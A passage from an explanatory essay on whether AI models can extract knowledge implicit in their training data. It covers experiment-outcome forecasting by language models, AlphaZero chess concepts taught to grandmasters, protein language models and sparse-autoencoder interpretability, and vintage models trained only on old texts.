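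A broader test used 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans. In *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 answer as fictitious participants of different ages, education levels and political views under each condition. They took the difference between the conditions as the predicted effect. Many of the studies had appeared after GPT-4's training data ended. An earlier version, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85 between the predicted and real effects, at least as high as human forecasters achieved.

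Predictions can correlate highly with the measured effects even when their sizes are wrong, because doubling every prediction leaves the correlation unchanged. GPT-4 overestimated the effects by a factor of about two, as the German newspaper taz reported in *KI in der Sozialwissenschaft*, and human forecasters also overestimated them. GPT-4's predictions were much less accurate for 15 large studies with field experiments. Survey answers are a favourable case for a model trained on what people write.

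The natural sciences look harder. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions drawn from physics, chemistry and biology experiments published after March 2025. Some are multiple choice, and others require a number or an explanation. Models released up to late 2025 got 14% to 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. When the experts thought a result was predictable without running the experiment, they were right about 80% of the time, and when they thought it wasn't, about 5%. The models were right about 20% of the time whether or not they judged a result predictable.

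The two studies measured confidence differently, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that models' confidence on BrainBench was a good guide to whether they were right. Luo and colleagues calculated confidence from the models' probabilities, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence. A model's probabilities may contain information that its stated confidence doesn't reflect.

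In machine learning, too, results have depended on how researchers obtained the predictions. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), leading models such as OpenAI's o3 did no better than chance at predicting which of two research ideas would score better on a set of benchmarks. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reported that small models fine-tuned on the outcomes of past comparisons could match or beat leading ones. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues also improved predictions for new studies by fine-tuning on old ones.

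By October 2026 the leading models could do part of this without special training. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions. They implemented the changes, measured the new scores, and asked five models to predict the results from the code and the proposed change. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting the direction of the score change in 82% of cases, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49 with the actual results. GPT-6 Astra reached an R² of 0.38, and the open model Kimi K3 reached 0.13.

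All five models underestimated large changes, the opposite of GPT-4's error in social science. Such forecasts could still save a lot of computing time. Under a simple statistical model, running only the forecaster's top-ranked idea gives, on average, a fraction √R² of the gain from the best idea, which is 70% for Opus 5.5.

Nobody could have published the results of these exact experiments beforehand, so memorisation is less of a concern than with BrainBench. But the competitions are old and public, and people have probably written about many similar changes. The strongest models also did better with more written reasoning (Opus 5.5 had an R² of only 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting), so prediction in this field involves more than adding up weak signals.

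### Chess ideas from AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess only by playing against itself, so it had no human sources to outperform. What it learned follows from the rules of chess, and some of it may be unknown to any human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many familiar human concepts in AlphaZero's network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) later looked for unfamiliar concepts and tried to teach them to people, in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

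With no labels to train a probe on, they used the fact that AlphaZero considers many continuations before it moves:

1. They took positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, preferred different moves. Whatever decided the choice was probably something the program had learned late in training.
2. They compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it rejected, and searched for a vector v that separated them. In the basic case this meant minimising the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, subject to v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ at every step t. Here zₜ⁺ and zₜ⁻ are the network's internal states in the chosen and rejected lines.
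3. They found other positions that fitted the same vector and used some of them to train an early version of AlphaZero that usually got such positions wrong. They kept the concept only if this version then improved on positions it hadn't seen. This step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates.
4. They tested whether they could reconstruct the vector more accurately from the patterns in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This eliminated another 27.1% of what was left.

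In one example, most players would develop a bishop to the square e3. AlphaZero first moves it to g5, where Black can chase it away by advancing a pawn, and then retreats it to e3. The advanced pawn leaves Black's king exposed, so this seemingly wasted move lets White later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still have the better position. If the pawn hadn't moved, the same sacrifice would lose.

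Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. They solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts, which were never described to them.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

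Together they went from 25% to 47%. Of the 13 concepts, they improved on eight, stayed level on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues acknowledge that this is a proof of concept, with only four grandmasters and about 50 puzzles in each round. The grandmasters may have learned something more general, such as to look for moves that seem unnatural. The researchers tested for this with the early version of AlphaZero, which learned faster from a concept's own positions than from random ones. They didn't repeat that control with the grandmasters, so it's uncertain whether the players learned the specific concepts.

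If the grandmasters did learn these ideas, they could not put them into words. The researchers offer their own descriptions but warn that these may not capture the ideas fully. Most of the elements, such as provoking a weakness or sacrificing material, were already familiar, and the grandmasters' new knowledge was recognising when to combine them.

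## Protein structure learned from sequences alone

AlphaZero's chess ideas follow from rules that people wrote. Protein sequences are a clearer case of data containing knowledge that no human put there, because evolution produced the sequences and nobody has ever known most of the protein shapes they imply.

A protein is a chain of amino acids. Biologists can write it as a string of letters, often a few hundred long, using one letter for each of the 20 common kinds of amino acid. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. Reading the letters has become cheap, but measuring a shape in the laboratory can take months or years. Databases therefore contain billions of sequences and only a little over 200,000 measured structures.

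### Why positions that touch mutate together

The table shows seven positions of an invented protein in four species:

| Species | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | M | K | L | A | G | E | V |
| B | M | K | L | S | G | E | V |
| C | M | E | L | A | G | K | V |
| D | M | E | L | S | G | K | V |

K (lysine) has a positive charge and E (glutamate) a negative one. Suppose folding brings positions 2 and 6 into contact, and the attraction between their charges helps hold the protein together. A mutation from K to E at position 2 puts two negative charges side by side. That weakens the protein, so the mutation tends to die out unless position 6 also changes, from E to K. Position 4 varies too, but independently of position 2.

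The mutual information is one bit between positions 2 and 6, because either letter determines the other, and zero between positions 2 and 4. No single row shows that 2 and 6 touch, so the contact is implied knowledge that can be inferred only by comparing rows. The inference is inductive and could be wrong, because two unrelated positions with K or E assigned at random would be opposite in all four species one time in 16. Real analyses use hundreds or thousands of related sequences, but close relatives inherited most of their letters from the same ancestor, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests.

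Correlation alone also produces false contacts. If position 6 touched position 40 as well, then 2 and 40 would vary together without touching. The usual remedy is to fit one model to all pairs at once:

P(x) ∝ exp( Σᵢ hᵢ(xᵢ) + Σᵢ<ⱼ Jᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) )

Here xᵢ is the letter at position i, hᵢ is that position's preference for particular letters, and Jᵢⱼ is the preference for particular pairs of letters at positions i and j. The model can explain the link between positions 2 and 40 through position 6 and leave J₂,₄₀ near zero. The pairs of positions with the strongest J are the predicted contacts. Enough contacts pin down a protein's shape, much as enough distances pinned down City 50337. Researchers proposed this approach in 1999, and by 2011 they were using predicted contacts to fold proteins in simulation (Rao, Meier and colleagues, 2020, *Transformer protein language models are unsupervised structure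 learners*).

AlphaFold2, the Google DeepMind system that made accurate structure prediction routine, also starts from an alignment of related sequences. So biologists already knew the general principle that touching positions mutate together, but they lacked the result of applying it to most individual proteins.

### Contact maps inside a language model

A protein language model gets no alignment and no hint that paired mutations matter. Its training hides about 15% of the amino acids in each sequence and rewards the model for filling them in:

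loss = −Σ log p(xᵢ | the letters still visible), summed over the hidden positions i

If training hides position 6 in the invented protein, a model that doesn't use position 2 can at best give K and E a probability of one half each, for a loss of one bit. A model that has linked the two positions has almost no loss. A transformer makes such links through attention heads, which assign each position a weight for every other position and draw more information from those with high weights. A head that gives position 2 a high weight when filling in position 6 has in effect marked the two as a pair.

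Rao and colleagues tested whether these weights could be used to predict contacts. They used ESM-1b, a model with 650 million parameters and 660 attention heads, and fitted a simple regression that turns the heads' weights for a pair of positions into a probability of contact. They fitted it on 20 proteins with known structures, and it used 102 of the heads. They then tested it on 14,842 other proteins, taking the L most probable contacts for a protein of length L and counting only pairs at least 24 positions apart in the chain. A prediction was correct if the two amino acids were within 8 ångströms of each other (less than a millionth of a millimetre). They compared the results with those of Gremlin, a standard program that fits the pairwise model to an alignment.

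| Method | Known structures used | Correct contacts |
|---|---|---|
| Gremlin, same sequences as ESM-1b | None | 31.3% |
| Gremlin, best available alignments | None | 39.3% |
| ESM-1b, single best head | 20, to choose the head | 29.3% |
| ESM-1b, average of ten best heads | 20, to choose the heads | 38.5% |
| ESM-1b, regression on one protein | 1 | 35.6% on average |
| ESM-1b, regression on 20 proteins | 20 | 41.1% |
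| ESM-1b, regression on Gremlin's predictions | None | 39.9% |

As with the Othello probes, the regression itself might have learned to predict the contacts. That is very unlikely, because it had few examples and did nearly as well when the researchers replaced the known structures with Gremlin's predictions. The attention heads must have learned the contacts from training on sequences. However, ESM-1b's lead over Gremlin at its best was small, and it did better on only 55% of the proteins.

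Some of the model's apparent errors were correct predictions. In one protein, the model predicted contacts that don't exist within the folded chain but do exist between two copies of the protein, which pair up to function.

### From ESM-2 to ESMC

Lin, Akin and colleagues (2023) scaled this up in *Evolutionary-scale prediction of atomic-level protein structure with a language model*. Their ESM-2 models had between 8 million and 15 billion parameters and trained on about 65 million sequences. Perplexity fell from 10.45 in the smallest model to 6.37 in the largest, on a scale where 20 is a blind guess among the 20 amino acids and 1 is a perfect prediction. Models that were better at predicting hidden amino acids also predicted the protein's structure more accurately.

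The researchers trained a second network to predict the positions of individual atoms from ESM-2's internal state. This training used measured structures, so only the language model, ESM-2, learned from sequences alone. With the largest ESM-2, predictions scored 0.72 and 0.55 on two sets of test proteins, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is the threshold for getting the overall fold right.

A fuller version, ESMFold, predicted structures for 617 million proteins in two weeks. The sequences came from DNA in environmental samples, mostly from microbes nobody had studied. ESMFold made 225 million of these predictions with high confidence, and about 28 million of those resembled no measured structure. As far as anyone can tell, the sequences implied these shapes but nobody had known them. Most remain unconfirmed, because ESMFold was meant to avoid the laboratory work needed to confirm them.

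ESM-2's gains levelled off in the largest models. In *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a lecture on ESM-2's successor, ESMC, Yoo attributes this to limited training data. ESMC was trained on 2.8 billion sequences. Researchers again fitted a regression to 20 proteins and tested it on 20,775 others. Accuracy kept rising with ESMC's size and compute.

Biohub (2026), the research organisation that released ESMC in May, built a new structure predictor on it called ESMFold2. On complexes of antibodies with their targets, ESMFold2 passed a standard accuracy threshold 50% of the time from single sequences, compared with 47% for AlphaFold3, which uses alignments, according to Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian*. ESMFold2's result still depends partly on alignments, because some of the structural training data came from AlphaFold2, according to Latent Space's *ESM*.

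Biohub also used ESMFold2 to design new proteins to bind five targets in cancer and immunology, and then made them. Depending on the target, 36–88% of the small designs bound successfully, as did 15–29% of the antibody-like ones. Designs against PD-L1, a protein that tumours use to suppress immune cells, restored the cells' signalling in laboratory tests. The designed sequences had little similarity to any in public databases, so the model can't simply have retrieved a known binder.

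Genome models apply similar methods to DNA, but the best known of them, Google DeepMind's AlphaGenome, doesn't learn from sequences alone. It takes up to a million DNA letters and predicts thousands of properties, such as how accessible a stretch of DNA is to the cell's machinery, after training on laboratory measurements of those properties. IBM reported in *AI models at IBM and DeepMind are pushing DNA toward a GPT era* that AlphaGenome beat existing tools on 22 of 24 tests of predicting what a mutation does. Protein models, by contrast, train only on sequences, so whatever they learn about shape must come from patterns in the letters.

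### Recurring motifs instead of the physics of folding

Forces between a protein's atoms make it fold, and it folds the same way whether or not related proteins exist. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024) asked in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs* whether ESM-2 had learned anything about those forces.

Zhang and colleagues first looked at shortened proteins. A cell can skip part of a gene when it makes a protein, which sometimes leaves the chain without a piece from the middle of its structure. One version of human myoglobin, for example, lacks two of the helices in the normal fold. This exposes a cleft lined with water-repelling amino acids that are normally buried, so the shortened chain probably doesn't keep its shape. ESMFold predicted that the rest of the protein would fold to within 0.81 ångströms of its shape in the full structure.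 AlphaFold2 made the same mistake, as did OmegaFold, which like ESMFold is based on a language model. Across 18 such proteins, the predictions generally matched the corresponding part of the full structure. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured what most of these shortened proteins do, but a model that calculated forces should at least have made less confident predictions.

The researchers then extracted ESM-2's pairwise preferences without using any known structures. They changed each amino acid in a protein to each of the 20 kinds in turn and recorded how the model's predictions changed at every other position. For a chain of length L, this gives L × 20 × L × 20 numbers, the same form as the J terms in the alignment model, and the two sets often looked alike. ESM-2's numbers identified contacts more accurately, with 80% of its strongest long-range predictions correct,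 compared with 67% for the alignment model.

To find out how much of the chain the model needs to predict a contact, the researchers hid an entire protein except for two touching segments of 11 amino acids each, then gradually revealed the rest. Revealing the amino acids next to the segments restored the predicted contact about two and a half to three times as efficiently as revealing amino acids at random. The contact often appeared all at once. In a starch-binding protein, the model predicted no contact between two helices almost 200 positions apart when 13 neighbouring amino acids were visible beside each, but predicted it completely with 14.

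That is how a lookup would behave. Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 stores many pairs of motifs (short recurring stretches of sequence) and detects when both motifs in a pair are present. They can't rule out that it also stores some complete folds, but it can predict contacts without them.

They also estimate how much there is to store. With 20,000 protein families, 256 positions per protein and about four contacts per position, each family has 512 touching pairs. Each pair has 20 × 20 possible combinations of letters, so

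20,000 × 512 × 400 ≈ 4 billion numbers

ESM-2 stopped improving much at around 3 billion parameters, which Zhang and colleagues note is the same order of magnitude. This may be a coincidence, especially if ESM-2 levelled off because it was short of data, as later ESMC results suggest.

The models' accuracy on a protein rises with the number of related sequences in the training data. This is expected if the models store motifs, but the number of relatives would make no difference to a model that had learned the physics. In one of the failures that Lin and colleagues report, ESM-2's perplexity on the protein was 16.6, not much better than guessing. ESMFold scored 0.64 on its structure, while AlphaFold2, which could use an alignment, scored 0.93.

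The motif account also predicts an exception for proteins that have few relatives but contain motifs common in other families. A language model can reuse what it learned about those motifs, whereas an alignment program starts afresh with each family. Rao and colleagues found that ESM-1b beat Gremlin on long-range contacts in proteins with fewer than 1,000 relatives, as one would expect if it shares what it learns between families. A language model should still fail on proteins whose motifs are rare.

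Biohub's successful designs are compatible with this account even though they resemble no known protein, because a new sequence can still be made of familiar motifs in a new arrangement. The designs show that the stored patterns work outside the sequences they came from, which is more than memorisation but doesn't require any knowledge of physics.

Hou and colleagues (2026) found that larger protein models can be worse at predicting how mutations affect a protein. When a model is nearly certain of the natural sequence, it gives almost every mutation the same low probability and can no longer tell harmful mutations from harmless ones. *Evolutionary Reasoning Does Not Arise in Standard Usage of Protein Language Models* argues that these models learn which amino acids are likely in a given context without inferring how the sequences are related. Like the network that fitted ellipses to planetary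 orbits, they predict well using regularities in the data rather than the underlying law.

### Looking for what the model has learned

Probes need labels, and the most interesting things a biological model has learned may have no name. Sparse autoencoders are a way round this. They split a model's internal state into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time, without using labels:

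f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b))

x̂ = W_dec f + b

Here x is the internal state at one amino acid, f is the list of features, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vector b so that the reconstruction x̂ is close to x and f has few non-zero entries. The version that Biohub used to analyse ESMC turns 2,560 numbers into 16,384 features and keeps only the 64 strongest for each amino acid. With so few active at once, each feature is more likely to correspond to one recognisable thing. Researchers then look at the proteins that activate a feature most strongly and try to work out what those proteins share.

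In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) applied this to the smallest ESM-2 model. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that corresponded closely to known biological concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs. Each layer's dictionary had 10,240 features, so about three quarters had no such match. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) compared features from a 3-billion-parameter ESM-2 with 476 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a database of expert-annotated proteins. The larger model had features for 233 of the concepts, while the smallest model had them for 72 or 95, depending on the type of autoencoder. But at most 13% of the larger model's features matched any concept.

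Some of the remaining features may reflect undiscovered biology. Others may mean nothing, since a sparse autoencoder returns features whether or not they are meaningful, just as symbolic regression returned formulas for the orbit network. Still others may correspond to things biologists know but don't record in Swiss-Prot. For instance, *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) investigates whether features track the local geometry of the folded chain. According to Latent Space, about 686 of ESMC's features relate to disordered regions, stretches of protein that never settle into a fixed shape, so the model has learned distinctions even where there is no structure to predict.

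Biohub used language-model agents to describe ESMC's features. As Yoo explains, the agents study the proteins that activate a feature, propose a description, and test it on proteins they haven't seen. This guards against descriptions that fit only the original examples, but a description can predict when a feature is active even if the feature doesn't reflect a real mechanism. A stronger check is to change a feature and see what happens, as researchers did with the Othello board. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026) notes that others have used features to steer the sequences a model generates. Steering shows what a feature does in the model, but establishing what it corresponds to in a cell requires an experiment on the protein.

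Biohub has grouped 6.8 billion proteins by what ESMC learned about them. The groups show evolutionary links between gene-editing enzymes on distant branches of life that existing databases had not recorded. Like the neglected materials near "thermoelectric", these links are promising leads, but biologists still have to test which enzymes work as the links suggest.

### Two findings from inside biological models

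A result published in January 2026 went further, because researchers tested it on new patients. The AI company Prima Mente had built Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA and on methylation, chemical marks on DNA that affect which genes are active. With a classifier on top, the model could detect Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in blood. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes how the two companies found out what the classifier was using:

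1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on Pleiades and traced which features drove the diagnosis. Nine features accounted for most of it, and all nine were strongly correlated with the length of the DNA fragments.
2. This surprised them, because the literature had linked Alzheimer's to methylation but not to fragment length. Cancer researchers already used fragment length for early detection.
3. They calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that were most consistently informative in a group of 81 people.
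4. They fitted a simple classifier to those 11 measures, without Pleiades, and tested it on 25 people from another study.

The score for such a test is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Fragment length scored 0.78, methylation scored 0.55, and estimates of which cells the DNA came from scored 0.54. All three together scored 0.84. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it isn't just detecting brain damage in general.

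Twenty-five people is a very small sample, however. The 95% confidence intervals, 0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation, overlap too much to establish that fragment length is the better marker. Fragment length could also reflect how the laboratories collected and stored the blood. Goodfire acknowledges both problems and says that tests on larger groups are under way. For now, this is a plausible new hypothesis with modest support, much like the fish oil hypothesis after its first trial.

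The other case concerns how cells pack DNA. Much of it winds around protein spools called nucleosomes, and the wound DNA forms larger domains. In August 2026, a team led by Julia Zeitlinger at the Stowers Institute in Kansas City published a method called PISA, which traces a model's prediction at one DNA letter back to every letter that influenced it. The team applied it to a model trained on measurements of where nucleosomes sit. The Stowers Institute's *Stowers scientists develop a new way to visualize what AI models learn* (2026) reports that PISA first exposed a bias from the measuring technique, and the researchers removed it mathematically. They could then see DNA sequences that position nucleosomes and, unexpectedly, also mark the domains' boundaries. Biologists normally need separate, expensive experiments to find those boundaries.

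The sequences mark the boundaries, but this doesn't prove that they create them. To find out, researchers would have to alter the sequences in living cells and check whether the boundaries move. Even so, the model had trained only on nucleosome positions, so the data implied a link to the domains even though nobody had asked about one.

### When nobody can explain a correct prediction

The best-confirmed results here are also the least explained. Biohub's designed proteins bind their targets in the laboratory, which is good evidence whether or not anyone knows how the model chose their sequences. Goodfire's finding is easy to understand but less well supported, because it is based on 25 people.

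An explanation gives some idea of where a prediction will fail. Zhang and colleagues found a shortened myoglobin among AlphaFold2's predicted structures in a public database. Its confidence score was 94.3 out of 100, although its shape is physically improbable, so a user could not have detected the problem from the score. A user who knows that these systems rely on evolutionary patterns has a reason to distrust the result, because evolution selected the full protein, and the shortened one only resembles it. Onkar Singh Gujral, who led a study of sparse autoencoders in protein models at MIT, said in IBM's *AI starts to explain itself in drug discovery labs* that understanding matters most for decisions such as choosing drug targets, where a company may spend years acting on one prediction.

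An explanation also lets people use a finding without the model. Any suitably equipped laboratory can measure DNA fragments, repeat the Alzheimer's test, and check whether storage conditions produce the same pattern. If Pleiades had only output a diagnosis, a sceptic could have measured its accuracy but would have had no specific cause of error to investigate. The Stowers team found its measuring bias by checking an explanation, whereas a model that reproduced the bias perfectly would have scored well on prediction.

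When Biohub published more than a billion predicted structures, it turned implied knowledge into stated knowledge, but nobody has looked at most of them, which affects who can be said to know the result. A biologist who opens one of the files learns a shape, if the prediction is correct, but not why the protein folds that way. Fine, Creeggan and colleagues (2026), in *Philosophy of Biology*, argue that theory can help with the problems that biology's very large datasets create, and these structures are another such dataset. With her group's DNA models, Zeitlinger wants to know "what the model had to learn to reproduce the data". She says prediction usually isn't the goal, because the group already has the data.

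## Models trained only on old books, and whether they can reach later discoveries

Most of the protein shapes that ESMFold predicted remain unconfirmed because nobody has measured the real ones. Researchers can avoid this problem with a vintage model, a language model trained only on text from before a chosen date. For example, they might train one on books printed before 1900 and then ask it about something discovered in 1905. Nobody knew the answer in 1900, so it can't be in the training text, but researchers can check the model's answer today.

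Later knowledge is hard to keep out of the training text, and there may be too little old text to train a capable model.

### The Einstein test

In February 2026, at a summit in New Delhi, Google DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis proposed training a model on what people knew up to 1911 to see whether it could rediscover general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis considers this a test of general AI, according to the Chinese newspaper report *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026).

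In May 2026, five researchers published a formal protocol called the Einstein Test:

1. Developers submit their system's design and training procedure to a testing team.
2. An expert committee picks a past breakthrough that the developers don't know about in advance, and compiles the knowledge available before it.
3. The testing team describes the problem scientists faced at the time, without pointing out clues that only hindsight shows to be important.
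4. The system can request experiments. If scientists of the period had done the experiment or could have, the team supplies the data.
5. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical discovery, or better.

According to NewsNowGR's *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk objected that passing the test would demonstrate superintelligence rather than general intelligence, because Einstein was so exceptional. His objection also implies that we would learn little from a failure, since practically every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed too.

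### Three vintage models

Talkie is a language model with 13 billion parameters, released in April 2026. Its developers trained it on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) first measured how well it anticipated the future. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* and calculated the model's surprise at each, which is its total loss in bits divided by the description's length in bytes (roughly, characters). Surprise rose for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

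This is a useful check on the cutoff but gives little evidence of whether a model can reach later discoveries. Most historical events depend on accidents and decisions that earlier documents don't imply, so even a perfect reasoner would find them surprising. New words also raise the score, whether or not the event was predictable.

The second test came closer to requiring a discovery. Talkie's training text predates digital computers, but the developers showed it a few short programs in the Python language and asked it to write others. They gave it and a series of smaller vintage models 100 attempts at each problem. The vintage models solved far fewer problems than models trained on the web, though they improved slowly with size. Every correct answer was either a single line or a small change to one of the examples. In the best case, the prompt included a function that encodes a message by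 shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. It may, but a model that copied the encoder and changed one character would also succeed occasionally in 100 attempts.

Talkie's developers tested how much the old text limited the model by training a "modern twin" on web text, with the same design and the same amount of computation. Talkie did about as well as its twin on basic language and arithmetic but worse on knowledge questions. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the knowledge gap.

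Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried the Einstein test more directly. He trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it descriptions of physical phenomena that led to quantum mechanics and relativity. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. The model suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in quanta. According to 张, this was one of a few interesting answers among many failures. The model mostly imitated the phrasing of old texts without working out how the phenomena were related.

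Even the good answer is hard to interpret, because Isaac Newton had described light as a stream of particles, so books from before 1900 already contained a version of the idea. To match Einstein's version, the model's answer would have had to include the claim that the energy of each pulse depends on the light's frequency.

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes the third model, TypewriterLM, which appeared in June 2026. It has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of English text from 1700 to 1913. The researchers focused on enforcing the cutoff and measuring how well it held, and did not ask the model to make scientific discoveries.

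Talkie's developers had hoped to release a model at the level of GPT-3 by the summer of 2026. In September, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) still described the 13-billion-parameter version as one of the largest vintage models.

### Later facts in the training text

Talkie can identify Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and name some of his laws. It can also give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Its developers had trained a classifier to find documents with anachronisms, but some of these documents stayed in the training data. Old books can have modern introductions and footnotes, and library catalogues contain wrong dates.

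Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to serials whose catalogue entries gave the year the series began. A volume from the 1960s could therefore be mistaken for a publication from before 1913.

To measure leakage, they first recorded the models' surprise at 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. Surprise rose for three vintage models around and after their cutoffs, but not for a modern Llama model, which had probably read about all of the events. An average over hundreds of events can't rule out a few leaks, so the researchers also asked the models to explain 1,744 of the events. A modern model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, marked the answers. The table gives the share of answers that added correct information to the description in the question, whether or not the year was right.

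| Model | Cutoff | Correct on earlier events | Correct on later events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie (chat version) | 1930 | 53.3% | 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM (larger tuning set) | 1913 | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 (Hla's model) | 1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.5% | 0.0% |

The last row shows why the third column is needed. TimeCapsuleLLM leaked nothing on this test because it could recall almost nothing, yet its output includes the modern phrase "Digitized by Google". TypewriterLM explained only a fifth of the events it was supposed to know. If leaked events are equally hard for it to recall, its training text may cover roughly 3% of the later events rather than 0.6%. This estimate is too high if some of its correct answers were lucky guesses. But leaked events probably appear in fewer documents than ordinary ones, which would make them harder to recall and the estimate too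 low.

Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, had worse problems with classical Chinese, because the digital collections don't give publication dates. Liu first dated each book by the first dynasty mentioned in its opening lines. This assigned the works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, to the sixth-century Liang dynasty. When Liu gave the resulting model a list of emperors' reign names up to the one in use in 1840, the model continued with the next one, which began in 1851.

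Liu rebuilt the collection and tested a new model on a history of the Qing dynasty compiled after 1914. Some passages are harder to predict than others for any model, so Liu divided the vintage model's surprise by a modern model's surprise at the same passages:

r(S) = surprise of vintage model on S / surprise of modern model on S

The ratio was 38% higher for events after 1840 than for events up to 1820. For other modern models tested the same way, it changed by at most about 1%. However, the rise was gradual and began before the cutoff, because most of the detailed court records in the model's training data end in 1820. The measure therefore reflects the mix of sources in the training data more than any exact date.

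Liu also searched the cleaned collection for later text, using signs that the cleaning rules had not used. Liu found at least four books from after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. None of the tests on the model had revealed them. This is a serious problem for the Einstein test, because a single overlooked page about relativity could give the model the answer, and the usual measures of leakage might well miss it.

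### Modern teachers and helpful prompts

A raw language model only continues text, so developers train it further to answer questions. There are no old chat transcripts for this, so Levine and colleagues began with etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, but then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained on its judgements. They also trained talkie on conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shapes the model's behaviour in modern ways. After this stage, an earlier, smaller version answered in lists, like a web article.

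A modern judge is a danger for work on discovery because it might reward answers that resemble modern physics. Hla's model is at even greater risk because, according to Luo and colleagues, its further training used answers that a modern language model wrote freely. TypewriterLM has the strictest safeguard. Its training answers could use only words from a given passage published before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". But Claude Opus still wrote the questions for the first 1,000 of these answers.

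The prompt can also give away part of the discovery. Hla gave Machina Mirabilis the elevator thought experiment that led Einstein towards general relativity. Someone inside a closed elevator accelerating through empty space would see dropped objects fall to the floor, as they do on Earth. A model that concludes from this that acceleration resembles gravity has done part of what Einstein did, but Einstein also had to think of the elevator. Even a prompt that only names the photoelectric effect shows the model which of thousands of phenomena deserves an explanation. The Einstein Test can't fully avoid this, since its testing team also has to name the problem.

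### Too little text, badly scanned

The text used to train a vintage model was all originally on paper and had to be transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that models trained on text from conventional scanning software learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on the same texts typed out by people. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI-based software transcribes old pages more accurately but sometimes inserts modern facts.

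The models are also weak. Luo and colleagues gave them two sets of multiple-choice questions from school science tests, and the next table shows the scores. Most questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

| Model | Parameters | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 3.3 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
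| Talkie | 13 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B (modern) | 4 billion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

Hla's model did no better than guessing on the harder school questions, so its failure to discover relativity gives us almost no evidence about whether the old record implied relativity or what a stronger model could infer from that record.

Modern tests understate what these models can do. When Luo and colleagues rewrote questions about everyday situations in the style of the 1800s, TypewriterLM's score rose from 36% to 40%, while Qwen3-4B's fell from 66% to 54%. But talkie also struggles with material from its own period. It had trouble filling gaps in passages on *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well models represent the past. Recent reasoning models scored over 90% on that task and on knowledge questions.

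Talkie's developers estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be a large improvement but still far less capable than the leading models of 2026, and the supply of text from before 1911 is fixed. Language is another limit, because talkie and TypewriterLM learned almost entirely from English text, whereas Einstein and many of the physicists he built on published in German.

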